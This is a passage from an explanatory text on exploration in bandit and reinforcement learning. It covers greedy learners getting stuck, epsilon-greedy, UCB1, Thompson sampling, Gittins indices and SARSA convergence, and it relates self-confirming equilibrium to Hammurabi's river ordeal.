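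The probability of getting stuck matters when judging a learner with a limited lifetime. If it were one in a million and the gap were 0.4, the expected loss from getting stuck would reach only 0.4 points after a million rounds, even though regret would still be linear. The theorem shows that a greedy learner with a decoy can fail permanently, but whether this is a practical worry depends on how likely it is in each problem.

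Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all problems in several standard families. In one family, the arms are points on a line and the rewards form an upside-down parabola whose curvature the learner knows. Suppose the true reward at point x is 0.9 − (x − 0.6)², so the best point is 0.6 and the reward at 0.2 is 0.74. The false curve 0.74 − (x − 0.2)² has the same curvature and gives the same reward at 0.2, but it peaks there. A learner that stays at 0.2 therefore can't tell which curve is true, even though it knows the curvature.

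When the greedy rule succeeds, the main reason is the structure of the problem. Slivkins and colleagues show that, under self-identifiability, any algorithm has sublinear regret if it avoids arms that the data have shown, with high confidence, to be inferior.

### When greedy learning succeeds

Greedy learning can work well when the situation keeps changing and the rewards follow a simple formula. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees information called the context before each choice, as a doctor sees a patient's records. In the linear version, an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of the context's features, and the learner has to find the weights.

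Suppose the diner's enjoyment of a dish depends in this way on its spiciness, freshness and price. If both restaurants change their menus independently and by enough, her meals will combine these features in many different proportions, whatever rule she uses to order. She can then work out every weight and predict how much she would enjoy a dish at a restaurant she never visits. Slivkins and colleagues prove that such a problem is self-identifiable when each arm's possible contexts vary in every direction, even if only slightly.

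The argument fails if the neglected arm has a feature that affects only its own reward. The skill of the cook at the station restaurant doesn't affect meals at the corner, so she learns nothing about its weight by eating at the corner. A model that gets every other weight right but rates that cook as terrible is then a decoy. Varied contexts also help little when the learner knows only that similar arms in similar contexts have similar rewards. It can then infer rewards only for arms close to those it has tried, so decoys are again the usual case.

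In *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) add a small random disturbance to each arm's features in every round and let the learner update after small batches of results. With this variety, the greedy learner does as well as any other algorithm on the same problem, up to factors that grow only as powers of log T. The measure is Bayesian regret, which averages regret over a prior distribution for the unknown weights.

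Their proof shows that the greedy learner's data are enough to simulate any rival algorithm slowed down by some factor Y. After t rounds, the greedy learner has at least as much information as the rival would after t/Y rounds, so its next choice is at least as good as the rival's at that point. Exploration comes from the disturbances, and the guarantee weakens as they get smaller.

In this model all arms share one set of weights. Raghavan and colleagues contrast it with work by Bastani and colleagues, in which each arm has its own weights, so results from one arm carry no information about another. Greedy learning still succeeds there, but only under a stronger assumption about variety. For any two arms, each must be better than the other in a constant share of rounds, so the learner keeps returning to both.

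Researchers disagree about how often real problems are varied enough. Jedor and colleagues doubt that many are, but they note that an extensive comparison of contextual bandit algorithms ranked the greedy one a very close second.

Their own case for greedy learning relies instead on having a very large number of good arms. Let N(ε) be the number of arms whose mean is within ε of the best. For every ε above zero, they prove that the greedy learner's regret is at most

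T × e^(−N(ε) × ε²/2) + 3εT + 6K/ε + Σ Δ(a)

The exponential term shrinks as the number of good arms grows, because bad luck has to eliminate more of them. With ε = 0.1, the exponential factor is 0.95 for ten good arms and 0.007 for a thousand. The term 3εT accounts for the loss from settling on a nearly optimal arm. The last two terms account for the loss from trying all the arms and discarding the bad ones, which is why having too many arms also hurts.

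This bound is no use for a fixed set of arms, because at least one of its first two terms grows linearly with T. But if there is a huge supply of arms with means spread evenly between 0 and 1, a learner that knows T can draw a random subset of about T^(3/5) arms, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its regret then grows roughly as T^(4/5), which is sublinear but not the best possible. Over short periods, greedy learning may beat algorithms designed to explore, because it settles on a good arm while they are still testing others.

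The learner can succeed here without finding the best arm. A diner in a city with a thousand good restaurants may still drop her favorite after one bad night, and her final choice may be largely accidental. She loses little because the city has so many other good restaurants.

### Crowds that behave like a greedy learner

A group of people can also act as a greedy learner. On a review site, each customer reads earlier reviews, buys one product and leaves a review. If customers pick the product with the best average rating, they are together running the greedy algorithm, even though each buys only once. Trying a neglected product would mostly help later customers, so no one has much reason to do it.

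Banihashem and colleagues had this setting in mind when they bounded the chance of failure. They also allow customers to be optimistic, pessimistic or inconsistent. After n reviews of a product, a customer may score it anywhere within √(η/n) of its average, where the constant η sets how far customers can stray from the averages. Whatever the mix of customers, there is a positive chance that nearly all of them choose the worse product. The lower bound on this chance falls exponentially as η rises, but for a fixed η it does not depend on the number of customers, so the expected total loss grows linearly with that number.

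Pessimistic customers are no more likely to try the neglected product than customers who take the averages at face value. Optimism helps because a product with few reviews gets the largest bonus. Not everyone has to be optimistic. If a fraction q of the customers always score products at the top of the range, the upper bound on total regret has a part that grows with the number of customers and a fixed part proportional to η/q, and having fewer optimists raises only the fixed part.

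People often get more than one try, which gives them a personal reason to experiment. Someone using an AI system to write a résumé may try several prompts, keep the best result and tell others what worked. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, ask whether this personal experimentation produces enough exploration for the group as a whole. Their model has two arms that give a reward of 0 or 1, and each user makes m choices in a row after seeing all earlier results. Users share the same prior beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule and plan their own m choices as well as possible. Each pull subtracts a small amount from the user's reward, and users may skip a turn.

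For any fixed m, the crowd still fails with positive probability. This holds whether users care about the sum of their rewards, the best one or the worst one, as long as the cost of a pull is small enough. Averaged over the prior, regret grows linearly with the number of users.

For example, suppose each user gets three tries, users expect A to pay at least 0.55 on average, and their prior for B is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure. Now suppose B fails twice. If a new user tried B and succeeded twice, its record would be three successes in six tries, counting the prior, so its expected reward would be 0.5, still below A's. Since even two successes would not make B look better than A for the third try, the user has no reason to try B. The next user is in the same position, so nobody tries B again, however good it is.

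Learning succeeds if rewards don't vary and users care only about the better of two tries, because the first user tries both arms and every later user knows which is better. It also succeeds in one version where only the best result counts, pulls have no cost, and users can't skip them. Once a user has succeeded, the remaining pulls can't lower their result, and choosing those pulls at random gives both arms a chance of being tried.

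Longer episodes may well make failure rarer. The 2026 lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially with m, so it guarantees very little for users who make dozens of attempts. How fast the actual probability falls is an open question.

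## What exploration rules do to the same bandit

The unlucky learner described earlier got 1 from arm A, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and 0 from arm B, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. If it is greedy, it never returns to B. An exploration rule changes how the learner picks its next arm but not how it records the results. Some rules send this learner back to B within a few rounds, while others take longer or occasionally fail. The rules also differ in how much reward the learner keeps giving up after it has found the better arm.

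### Epsilon-greedy

Under the simplest rule, the learner picks an arm uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average. If ε is 0.1, it pulls B with probability 0.05 in each round.

The first retry succeeds four times in five. When it does, B has one success in two pulls, an average of 0.5. A's average has usually fallen close to 0.4 by then, so the learner prefers B. If the retry fails, the learner waits about another 20 rounds for the next one. It loses about 8 points during each wait, and one or two waits are usually enough for it to switch to B.

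The rule keeps exploring after the learner has found the better arm. The learner still pulls A in 5 percent of rounds, so it loses an average of 0.02 points a round for as long as the rule runs. Over 1,000 rounds it loses 20 points, far less than the 400 that a stuck learner loses, but its regret still grows linearly.

A learner that knows the number of rounds T in advance can choose ε to suit it. Foster and Rakhlin bound the regret, ignoring constants and logarithms, by

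√(KT/ε) + εT

where K is the number of arms. The first term is the cost of acting on poor estimates and the second is the cost of the random pulls. The two balance when ε is about (K/T)^(1/3), which gives regret of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). By this formula, a learner with 1,000 rounds should explore ten times as often as one with a million. Exploring only at the start and then committing to the arm with the best average achieves the same rate, if the learner picks the right length for the trial period.

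### Optimistic starting values

A learner can also stay greedy but begin with estimates that are too high. Every arm then looks attractive until the learner has tried it enough to find out otherwise.

The starting value must count toward the average. The diner's averaging rule sets α to 1 for the first meal at each restaurant, so the first result erases whatever she expected. Suppose instead that the learner credits each arm with one imaginary success. After the unlucky start, A's average is 2/2 and B's is 1/2. A's average drifts down toward 0.4, so it eventually drops below 1/2 and the learner returns to B. If B fails again, its average falls to 1/3, which is below A's true mean, and the learner may never come back. B fails on its first two pulls in 4 percent of runs.

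With five imaginary successes, B can survive seven failures in a row, because its average is still 5/12, which is above 0.4. An eighth would lower it to 5/13, or 0.38, but eight straight failures happen only about once in 390,000 runs. The imaginary successes also inflate A's average at first. With k of them, the learner needs roughly k/2 pulls of A to bring that average down to 0.8, so using five reduces its total reward by only about one point.

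Exploration stops once real results outweigh the imaginary ones. If A improved to 0.95 after the learner had settled on B, the learner would probably not detect the change.

### UCB1

UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The UCB1 algorithm gives each arm the score

average + √(2 ln t / n)

and pulls the arm with the highest score. Here t is the total number of pulls so far, n is the number of pulls of that arm, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Each pull of A raises t but leaves B's n unchanged, so B's bonus grows for as long as the learner neglects it.

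The learner takes longest to return if A pays every time:

| Pulls so far | A's score | B's score | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.18 | 1.18 | A |
| 3 | 2.05 | 1.48 | A |
| 4 | 1.96 | 1.67 | A |
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.79 | A |
| 6 | 1.85 | 1.89 | B |

The learner therefore returns to B by the seventh pull at the latest, and sooner if A fails once. Since A pays with probability 0.4, 84 percent of learners return to B on the fifth pull, about 10 percent on the sixth and 6 percent on the seventh.

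Foster and Rakhlin explain why this kind of optimism works. If the bonus is large enough, then with high probability every arm's score is at least as high as its true mean. In that case, the highest score is at least the best arm's true mean, so the loss from pulling the arm with that score can't exceed the difference between its score and its own true mean. The loss can be large only if the learner is very uncertain about that arm, and pulling it reduces the uncertainty. With a slightly different bonus from UCB1's, they prove that regret is at most of order √(KT log T) on any problem. No algorithm can guarantee better than order √(KT) on every problem, so their bound is close to the best possible.

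The bonus has to keep growing with t. If it were √(1/n) instead, B's score would be 0.38 after seven straight failures and would stay there, and A's score could remain above it forever. The customers that Banihashem and colleagues studied can fail for the same reason. UCB1 corresponds to an extreme version of their model in which η grows with the logarithm of the number of customers.

### Thompson sampling

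Thompson sampling is a Bayesian rule that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean. In every round, it samples one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the higher value. The probability that it pulls an arm therefore equals the probability, given its beliefs, that the arm is the best.

If the learner starts out regarding every mean between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after one success from A and one failure from B, it thinks B is better with probability

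∫₀¹ 2a(1 − a)² da = 1/6

so it has a one in six chance of pulling B in the next round. As A's results accumulate around 0.4, this chance rises to that of B's mean being above 0.4, which is 0.6², or 36 percent. Further failures make retries rarer but never rule them out. After five failures and no successes, the learner still tries B about once in 21 rounds.

Once the learner has estimated B's success rate at about 0.8, it also almost stops choosing A, which epsilon-greedy never does. If A has succeeded four times in ten pulls, the draw for A exceeds 0.8 only about once in 500 rounds.

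Foster and Rakhlin bound its Bayesian regret by √(KT ln K). Their proof shows that a round can have a large expected loss only if its result is likely to reveal something about which arm is best. There is a limited amount to learn about this, which limits the total regret.

### How little regret is possible

Even a good learner has to keep checking the arm that looks worse. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on how often. It applies to any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every problem of the given kind. This condition excludes a learner that always pulls B, which would have no regret here but linear regret if A were better. For all the others, as T grows, regret is at least about

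Σ Δ(a) / KL(a, a*) × ln T

The sum runs over the inferior arms, and Δ(a) is the gap between arm a and the best arm a*. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results from one distribution show that they did not come from another. For two arms that pay 0 or 1, with A at 0.4 and B at 0.8, it is

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.38

If A really paid 0.8, the chance that n pulls would make it look like a 0.4 arm would be roughly e^(−0.38n). Over T rounds, the learner must keep the probability of this mistake to about 1/T, because the mistake could reduce its reward in every round. It therefore needs about ln T / 0.38 pulls of A. Each pull loses 0.4 points, so the minimum regret is about 1.05 × ln T.

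The table compares this with rough estimates for the unlucky learner:

| Rule | Points lost after 1,000 rounds | Points lost after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, stuck on A | 400 | 400,000 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 35 | 20,000 |
| UCB1 | 20 | 67 |
| Lai–Robbins formula | 7 | 14 |

The UCB1 figures are based on the number of pulls of A at which the two scores are equal, assuming both averages are at their true values. The Lai–Robbins formula holds only in the limit, so its figures are a guide to scale, not strict minimums. The choice between epsilon-greedy and UCB1 makes little difference over 1,000 rounds, but over a million rounds epsilon-greedy loses about 300 times as much. According to Foster and Rakhlin, a refinement called KL-UCB attains the constant in the Lai–Robbins bound.

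### When SARSA finds the best policy

In problems with many states, SARSA has an extra difficulty because its value estimates include the effects of its own exploratory moves. If its exploration rate stays constant, it estimates the values of a policy that keeps making random moves.

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, prove that SARSA's estimates converge to the optimal values, and its policy to an optimal one, if the way it chooses actions meets two conditions:

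1. In every situation that the learner visits infinitely often, it tries every action infinitely often.
2. In the limit, it is greedy with respect to its estimates.

They call such a learner "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE. The theorem also requires a finite number of situations and actions, a separate stored estimate for each situation-action pair, and rewards with finite variance. The step sizes must add up to infinity so that the learner can correct any starting error, and their squares must add up to a finite number so that it eventually stops reacting to noise.

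The proof treats SARSA as Q-learning with an error. SARSA's target differs from Q-learning's by

γ [Q(s′, a′) − max Q(s′, ·)]

which is zero whenever the next action is greedy. As exploration fades, this error fades on average too, and the argument that Q-learning converges then works for SARSA.

Exploration has to fade because it can change which action is worth more. In a small example with a discount factor of 0.9, two actions in one state are worth 75.8 and 74.9 to a learner that always acts optimally afterwards. If half of the learner's actions are exploratory, the same two actions are worth 58.6 and 58.8, so the order reverses. The first action leads to a state where one of the moves is bad, and a learner that explores this much will sometimes make it.

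One schedule that meets both conditions is epsilon-greedy with ε = c/n, where n counts visits to the situation and c is between 0 and 1. Random choices become rarer, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so the learner never stops making them. With c = 0.9, half of the learners stuck on A retry B by round 11, but 6 percent still have not by round 1,000. Every learner eventually returns to B with probability 1, but the average wait is infinite because a few learners wait so long.

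Singh and colleagues point out that a learner whose exploration fades adapts more and more slowly if the world changes, whereas one that explores at a constant rate stays adaptable but never fully settles on the best actions. They also note that purely greedy learners have done very well in practice, including a backgammon program that was then the best in the world. The dice may have helped that program by taking it to positions it would not have chosen.

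### Why a rational learner may stop

The rules so far bring a learner back to B so that it can eventually find the better arm. If a learner gives more weight to early rewards than late ones, it may be reasonable to stop exploring. Economists call the outcome incomplete learning, which means that even with unlimited rounds, there is a positive chance that the learner tries the best action only a finite number of times.

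Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this idea to a shop that can charge one of two prices and does not know how likely customers are to buy at either. Each customer's decision tells the shop only about the price it quoted. The shop wants to maximize its total expected discounted profit, so it chooses prices partly to learn about demand. Rothschild showed that even a shop that does this perfectly will eventually keep to one price, which may be the less profitable one. Two shops facing the same demand can therefore charge different prices permanently, only because their early customers behaved differently.

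The same thing can happen with the two arms. Suppose A now gives a reward of exactly 0.4 every round, and the learner knows this. B gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the learner considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward in the next round is worth 90 percent of one now. Pulling A forever is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4 points.

In principle the learner can plan ahead by treating its beliefs as the situation it is in. Each result moves it to a new set of beliefs, with known probabilities. Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2022), in *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits*, note that solving this planning problem directly is generally infeasible. For independent arms, though, the statisticians John Gittins and David Jones gave each arm a number, now called the Gittins index, and proved that always pulling the arm with the highest index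 is optimal. An arm's index is the sure payment per round that would make the learner indifferent between taking the payment forever and pulling the arm for as long as it likes before switching to the payment.

A's index is always 0.4. Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules in Clinical Trials*, published tables that give B's. They list the total discounted value, so with γ = 0.9 their figures of 7.028, 5.001 and 3.796 have to be divided by 10. Converted to payments per round, B's index is:

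| Discount factor | No results yet | One failure | Two failures | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the learner tries B first and tries it again after one failure. After two failures, B's index is 0.38, just below A's 0.4, so the learner switches to A. Pulling A doesn't change either index, because A's expected reward is already known, so the learner never pulls B again.

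The calculation behind this decision weighs one more trial against going straight to A. After one failure, the learner expects B to succeed with probability 1/3. A success would make its future worth about 5.24 points, while a failure would send it back to A, worth 4. Trying B is therefore worth

1/3 + 0.9 × (1/3 × 5.24 + 2/3 × 4) = 4.31

which is more than 4. After two failures, the chance of success is 1/4, and a success would raise the value of the future only to about 4.46:

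1/4 + 0.9 × (1/4 × 4.46 + 3/4 × 4) = 3.95

If B's true mean reward is 0.8, its first two tries both fail in 0.2², or 4 percent, of runs. Longer unlucky sequences, such as one success and four failures, bring the share of runs in which the learner abandons B to about 4.3 percent. In those runs the learner permanently loses 0.4 points a round.

When the learner stops trying B after two failures, it still assigns a probability of 0.6³, or 22 percent, to B being better than A. It stops because another trial would reduce its expected immediate reward by more than the discounted gain it expects from possibly discovering that B is better. The resulting policy is still self-confirming, so a lasting mistake does not by itself show that a learner's reasoning is faulty.

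More patient learners make the mistake less often. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the learner gives up after a single failure, which happens in 20 percent of runs. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proves that very patient learners resemble UCB algorithms, because when rewards are normally distributed and γ approaches 1, an arm's Gittins index approaches the γ-quantile of the learner's beliefs about its mean. For γ = 0.99, the learner is 99 percent sure that the mean does not exceed this value. The match can be poor for less patient learners. After two failures of B, the 0.9-quantile is 0.54, well above the index of 0.38, and a learner that used the quantile as its score would try B again.

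Whether incomplete learning counts as a failure depends on the goal. Cohen and Treetanthiploet list it among the problems that common bandit algorithms leave unaddressed. The learner in this example does badly on undiscounted regret, because a 4.3 percent chance of losing 0.4 a round gives linear regret. Yet no other policy has a higher expected discounted reward under the learner's prior. Katehakis and Derman read the discount factor as the probability that a clinical trial continues after each patient. If the trial has a 10 percent chance of stopping each time, a discovery will on average benefit only a few more patients, so it makes sense to give up little reward to make one.

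### Long sequences and dangerous trials

Random exploration works for two arms because a single random choice is enough to test B. It works far less well when a reward requires many correct choices in a row. Foster and Rakhlin describe a problem called the combination lock. At each step, one of two actions moves the learner forward and the other ends the attempt. The learner receives a reward only if it gets every step right. With 20 steps, a learner that chooses at random succeeds once in 2²⁰ attempts on average, or about once in a million.

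Epsilon-greedy can do even worse. If the learner has learned to prefer the wrong action at every step and ε is 0.1, it chooses correctly with probability 0.05 each time, so the chance of 20 correct choices in a row is about 1 in 10²⁶.

A more systematic learner can do much better if it can see how far it got. It returns to the furthest point it has reached and tries a new action there. Each failure rules out one wrong action, so it opens a 20-step lock within 21 attempts. The UCB-VI algorithm, which Foster and Rakhlin analyze, applies the same idea to problems where actions have uncertain effects. It gives rarely tried actions a bonus and calculates values backward from the last step, so a bonus late in the sequence also raises the estimated value of the earlier steps that lead to it. The number of attempts UCB-VI needs grows only as a power of the number of situations, actions and steps.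 This is practical when the learner can keep a separate count for each situation, but large neural networks are used on problems with far too many situations for that. Foster and Rakhlin consider it unclear how much deliberate exploration helps such systems in practice, and developers often use a simpler entropy bonus that rewards varied choices.

Some trials are also too harmful to repeat. Over 1,000 rounds, epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 makes about 50 random pulls of the arm with the lower estimated value. If each of those pulls had a 1 percent chance of destroying the machine, the chance of destroying it during the run would be 39 percent. The UCB1 bonus has the same problem, since it grows until the learner tries the arm again, however harmful the trial might be.

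SARSA offers partial protection because its estimates account for its own exploratory mistakes. Singh and colleagues explain that a robot that learns this way will tend to avoid areas where a random move is dangerous. But their convergence theorem assumes that the learner can get from every situation to every other, which rules out irreversible steps. A robot that has fallen down a stairwell can't go back to the top and try the other action, so it can't meet the requirement to try everything infinitely often.

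## Self-confirming equilibrium and the river ordeal of Hammurabi

A bandit learner can pull any arm in any round, so its own choices determine which arms it learns about. But in a game with several players, a player may hold a false belief about a situation that arises only after another player does something unusual. Economists have worked out which of these beliefs patient players will discover are false and which can last.

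### Beliefs that have to be right only where play goes

*Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) defines a Nash equilibrium as a situation in which each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct. A strategy covers every situation in which a player might have to move, so the players' beliefs must be correct even about situations that never arise. People who learn only by playing have no obvious way to acquire such beliefs.

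Self-confirming equilibrium drops that requirement. Each player still responds best to their beliefs, but those beliefs need to be correct only along the path of play, meaning in the situations that actually occur. Fudenberg and Levine (1993) point out in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* that players who repeat such an equilibrium never observe anything that contradicts their beliefs. Pierpaolo Battigalli had arrived at the idea independently in 1987, under the name conjectural equilibrium.

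Fudenberg and Levine's *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2006) contains an example game in which three players move in turn. Each can drop out, which ends the game, or pass the move to the next player.

| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 drops out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 drops out | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 3 drops out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
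| Everyone passes | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Player 3 would pass, because 2 is better than 1. If Player 2 knew this, she would pass too, and so would Player 1. But suppose Player 2 thinks Player 3 will probably drop out. Passing then has an expected payoff below 1, so she drops out whenever her turn comes. The game ends before Player 3 moves, so Player 2 never learns that passing would have doubled her payoff. Player 1 correctly expects her to drop out, so he drops out first and takes his 1 point.

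Laboratory experiments suggest that people lose a lot through this kind of ignorance. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, distinguish between losses that players could recognize from what they had already seen and losses they could discover only by trying something else. Proposers' undiscovered losses were three to five times as large as the losses responders knowingly accepted by rejecting low offers. However, subjects typically played only about ten rounds, which gave them little reason to test other offers, so the experiments don't show whether their ignorance would have lasted.

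### One learner against nature

The theory also applies to a single learner if the environment counts as a second player, which economists call nature. Nature's strategy is the true probability of each outcome. The diner's choice between two restaurants then fits the definition closely:

| In the game | In reinforcement learning | For the diner |
|---|---|---|
| The player's strategy | Policy | Go to the corner restaurant |
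| Nature's strategy | True average rewards | Corner 6, station 8 |
| The player's beliefs | Estimated action values | Corner 6, station 3 |
| Beliefs correct on the path | Correct estimate for the chosen action | Corner 6 |
| Nash equilibrium | Best policy | Go to the station restaurant |

With one player, a Nash equilibrium is the best choice, because a player with correct beliefs about nature would make it. A self-confirming policy is therefore a self-confirming equilibrium in which the learner is not making the best choice.

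Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017), in *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, show that a person who experiments intelligently can end up in a self-confirming equilibrium. Their decision maker updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and cares about the future, but is not infinitely patient. Under a consistency assumption, actions and beliefs converge with probability 1. The final action maximizes expected immediate reward under the final beliefs, which include only models that correctly predict what that action reveals. The rational bandit learner that gave up on arm B is an example.

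How much a person learns depends on what they see after each choice. In one of Battigalli and colleagues' examples, an urn holds black, yellow and green balls, and the player knows only that a third are black. She names a color before each draw and wins a euro if it comes up. If she finds out only whether she has won, she learns nothing by betting on black about how many of the other balls are yellow. If they are all yellow, she could double her average winnings by betting on yellow instead. If she saw every ball drawn, all three bets would be equally informative, and she would soon discover that yellow was the better bet.

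Dislike of uncertainty makes her less likely to experiment. In the extreme case, she judges each bet by the worst odds it could have. The urn may contain no yellow balls, so she values a bet on yellow at nothing, while she knows that a bet on black pays a third of a euro on average. Battigalli and colleagues call well-tested actions "certainty traps" because she knows their risks from experience but doesn't know the risks of the alternatives.

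*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) extends the concept to players who suspect that all their models are wrong. Formenti proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of possible equilibrium actions. But greater aversion to uncertainty does not always enlarge that set.

### The river and the lightning

The law code of Hammurabi, an ancient Babylonian king, settled some accusations by making the accused jump into a river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death for making a false charge, and the accused took the accuser's house. The law makes sense only if the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent.

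Fudenberg and Levine call any false belief a superstition, including this one. Their term covers more than superstitious behavior like the pigeons', which had no effect on their reward. In Fudenberg and Levine's simplified version of the law, an accuser's choice does affect his reward.

A suspect decides whether to commit a crime. If he doesn't, the game ends and he and the accuser both get 0. If he does, the accuser either names him truthfully or names an innocent person. Whoever the accuser names goes into the river. Suppose the river drowns half of the people who enter it, guilty or not. The crime is worth 2 points to the suspect, a false accusation is worth 3 to the accuser, and either of them loses 10 points if punished.

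An accuser who tells the truth faces punishment half the time, when the guilty suspect survives, so he gets −5 on average. If he lies, the risk is the same but he gains 3 points, so he gets −2. He would do better to lie. But if he believes that innocent people never drown, he expects certain punishment for lying:

| The accuser's choice | True average payoff | Payoff he expects |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0.5 × (−10) = −5 | −5 |
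| Lie | 3 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2 | 3 − 10 = −7 |

He therefore tells the truth, and his experience never contradicts his belief, because he sees half of the guilty suspects drown, as he expected, and sees no innocent people in the river. He would still tell the truth if he were less certain. If he thinks innocent people drown with probability r, lying is worth 3 − 10(1 − r), which is below −5 when r is less than 0.2.

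The accuser's honesty deters crime. A criminal would get 2 if the accuser lied, but he gets 2 − 5 = −3 if the accuser tells the truth, which is worse than the 0 he gets by not committing the crime.

Fudenberg and Levine ask why, if people will believe this about a river, they aren't simply told that lightning strikes criminals, which would deter crime without witnesses or judges. In their lightning game, the suspect decides whether to commit a crime, and lightning strikes him with the same probability either way. Crime brings a gain of 2, and being struck brings a loss of 10. If the probability of a strike is 0.1, staying honest is worth −1 and crime is worth 2 − 1 = 1. Someone who believes that lightning always strikes criminals expects 2 − 10 = −8 from crime and stays honest.

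A patient young person will nevertheless test this belief. Suppose he is 95 percent sure of it and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that lightning ignores guilt. One crime has an expected payoff of 0.95 × (−8) + 0.05 × 1 = −7.55, which is 6.55 points worse than honesty. But he thinks there is a 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 chance that he will escape unhurt and discover that the belief is false. He would then gain 2 points in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.99, all later rounds together count as much as 99 present ones, so the expected benefit is

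0.045 × 2 × 99 = 8.91

This exceeds the cost, so he commits the crime. In fact, 90 percent of people who try it escape unhurt, and the belief soon stops deterring anyone.

The river also makes the accuser's choice depend on his belief about what happens to innocent people in the water, which a simple rule against lying would not do. Fudenberg and Levine consider a version without a river, in which the accuser never faces punishment and a truthful accusation always convicts. The accuser in that version can see that lying has a payoff of 3 and honesty a payoff of 0, so he lies without needing to experiment.

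### Why distance from the path matters

Suppose nobody commits crimes. A situation is one step off this path if a single deviation leads to it, so whether lightning strikes a criminal is one step off. What the river does to an innocent person is two steps off, because someone must commit a crime and then someone else must lie about it.

Fudenberg and Levine prove that this difference matters when people learn rationally. Their model randomly matches suspects and accusers from large populations in every round. Each person plays many times, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, experiments optimally and is eventually replaced by a newcomer. Newcomers' prior beliefs may strongly favor some possibilities but don't rule any out. Fudenberg and Levine then ask what behavior remains in the limit, first as lives become very long and then as people become very patient.

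The accuser's problem shows why a patient person may not experiment. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the river ignores guilt and an 80 percent chance that it never drowns the innocent. One lie has an expected payoff of 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−7) = −6, only 1 point worse than the truth. If the innocent person drowns, which he thinks has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, he will know that the river ignores guilt and will gain 3 points from every later lie. If q is the chance that he has to make an accusation in any later round, the expected benefit is

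0.1 × 3 × 99q = 29.7q

An accuser with a case in every round would expect to gain 29.7 points by giving up 1, so he would lie immediately. With a case once in a hundred rounds, he would expect to gain only 0.3 points, so he tells the truth every time. The break-even rate is about one case in 30 rounds. Accusers rarely get cases because suspects have correctly learned that crime isn't worthwhile, so accusers have too little to gain from lying to discover their mistake.

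Fudenberg and Levine call the equilibrium in this situation subgame-confirmed. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onward. A Nash equilibrium is subgame-confirmed if play is also self-confirming in every subgame that begins one step off the equilibrium path. The honest, crime-free outcome of the river game meets this definition because the suspect is right about what follows a crime, and once a crime has happened, the accuser sees nothing that contradicts his beliefs. The crime-free outcome of the lightning game isn't even a Nash equilibrium, because the suspect is wrong about what would happen if he committed a crime.

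Their results support both halves of the contrast:

- Anything that lasts with very long-lived, very patient learners is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player makes an obviously bad final move.
- In games where each player moves at most once, any subgame-confirmed equilibrium can produce an outcome that lasts, under some technical conditions on ties and randomization.

The theorem shows only that two-step mistakes can last under suitable prior beliefs. With other priors, the same population may reach a different outcome.

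The three-player game works the same way. Suppose Player 1 drops out because he thinks Player 2 would drop out too. If he is wrong but patient, he will try passing, get 2 points and change his mind. But if Player 2 does drop out because of her false belief about Player 3, Player 1's experiment gets him nothing and confirms his belief. Player 2 could correct her own belief by passing, but she gets a turn only when Player 1 experiments.

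More patient accusers are more willing to experiment. With a discount factor of 0.999, the break-even rate falls to about one case in 300 rounds. The superstition survives in Fudenberg and Levine's limit because they lengthen lives first, which makes crime rare enough at each level of patience. If an outside cause kept the crime rate constant, sufficiently patient accusers would eventually test the river.

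Fudenberg and Levine say that their game is only loosely based on the Babylonian code. They treat players as families or gangs so that a drowned person's knowledge isn't lost. They also assume that accusers can't create their own cases, but a man can do this by murdering his wife and blaming a stranger. They have little information about how common such crimes were, so the game offers only a possible explanation for why the ordeal lasted.

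### Mistakes that expose themselves when tried

The economist Robert Lucas warned that a relationship measured under one government policy may not hold under another. Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 paper connects this warning, known as the Lucas critique, to self-confirming equilibrium.

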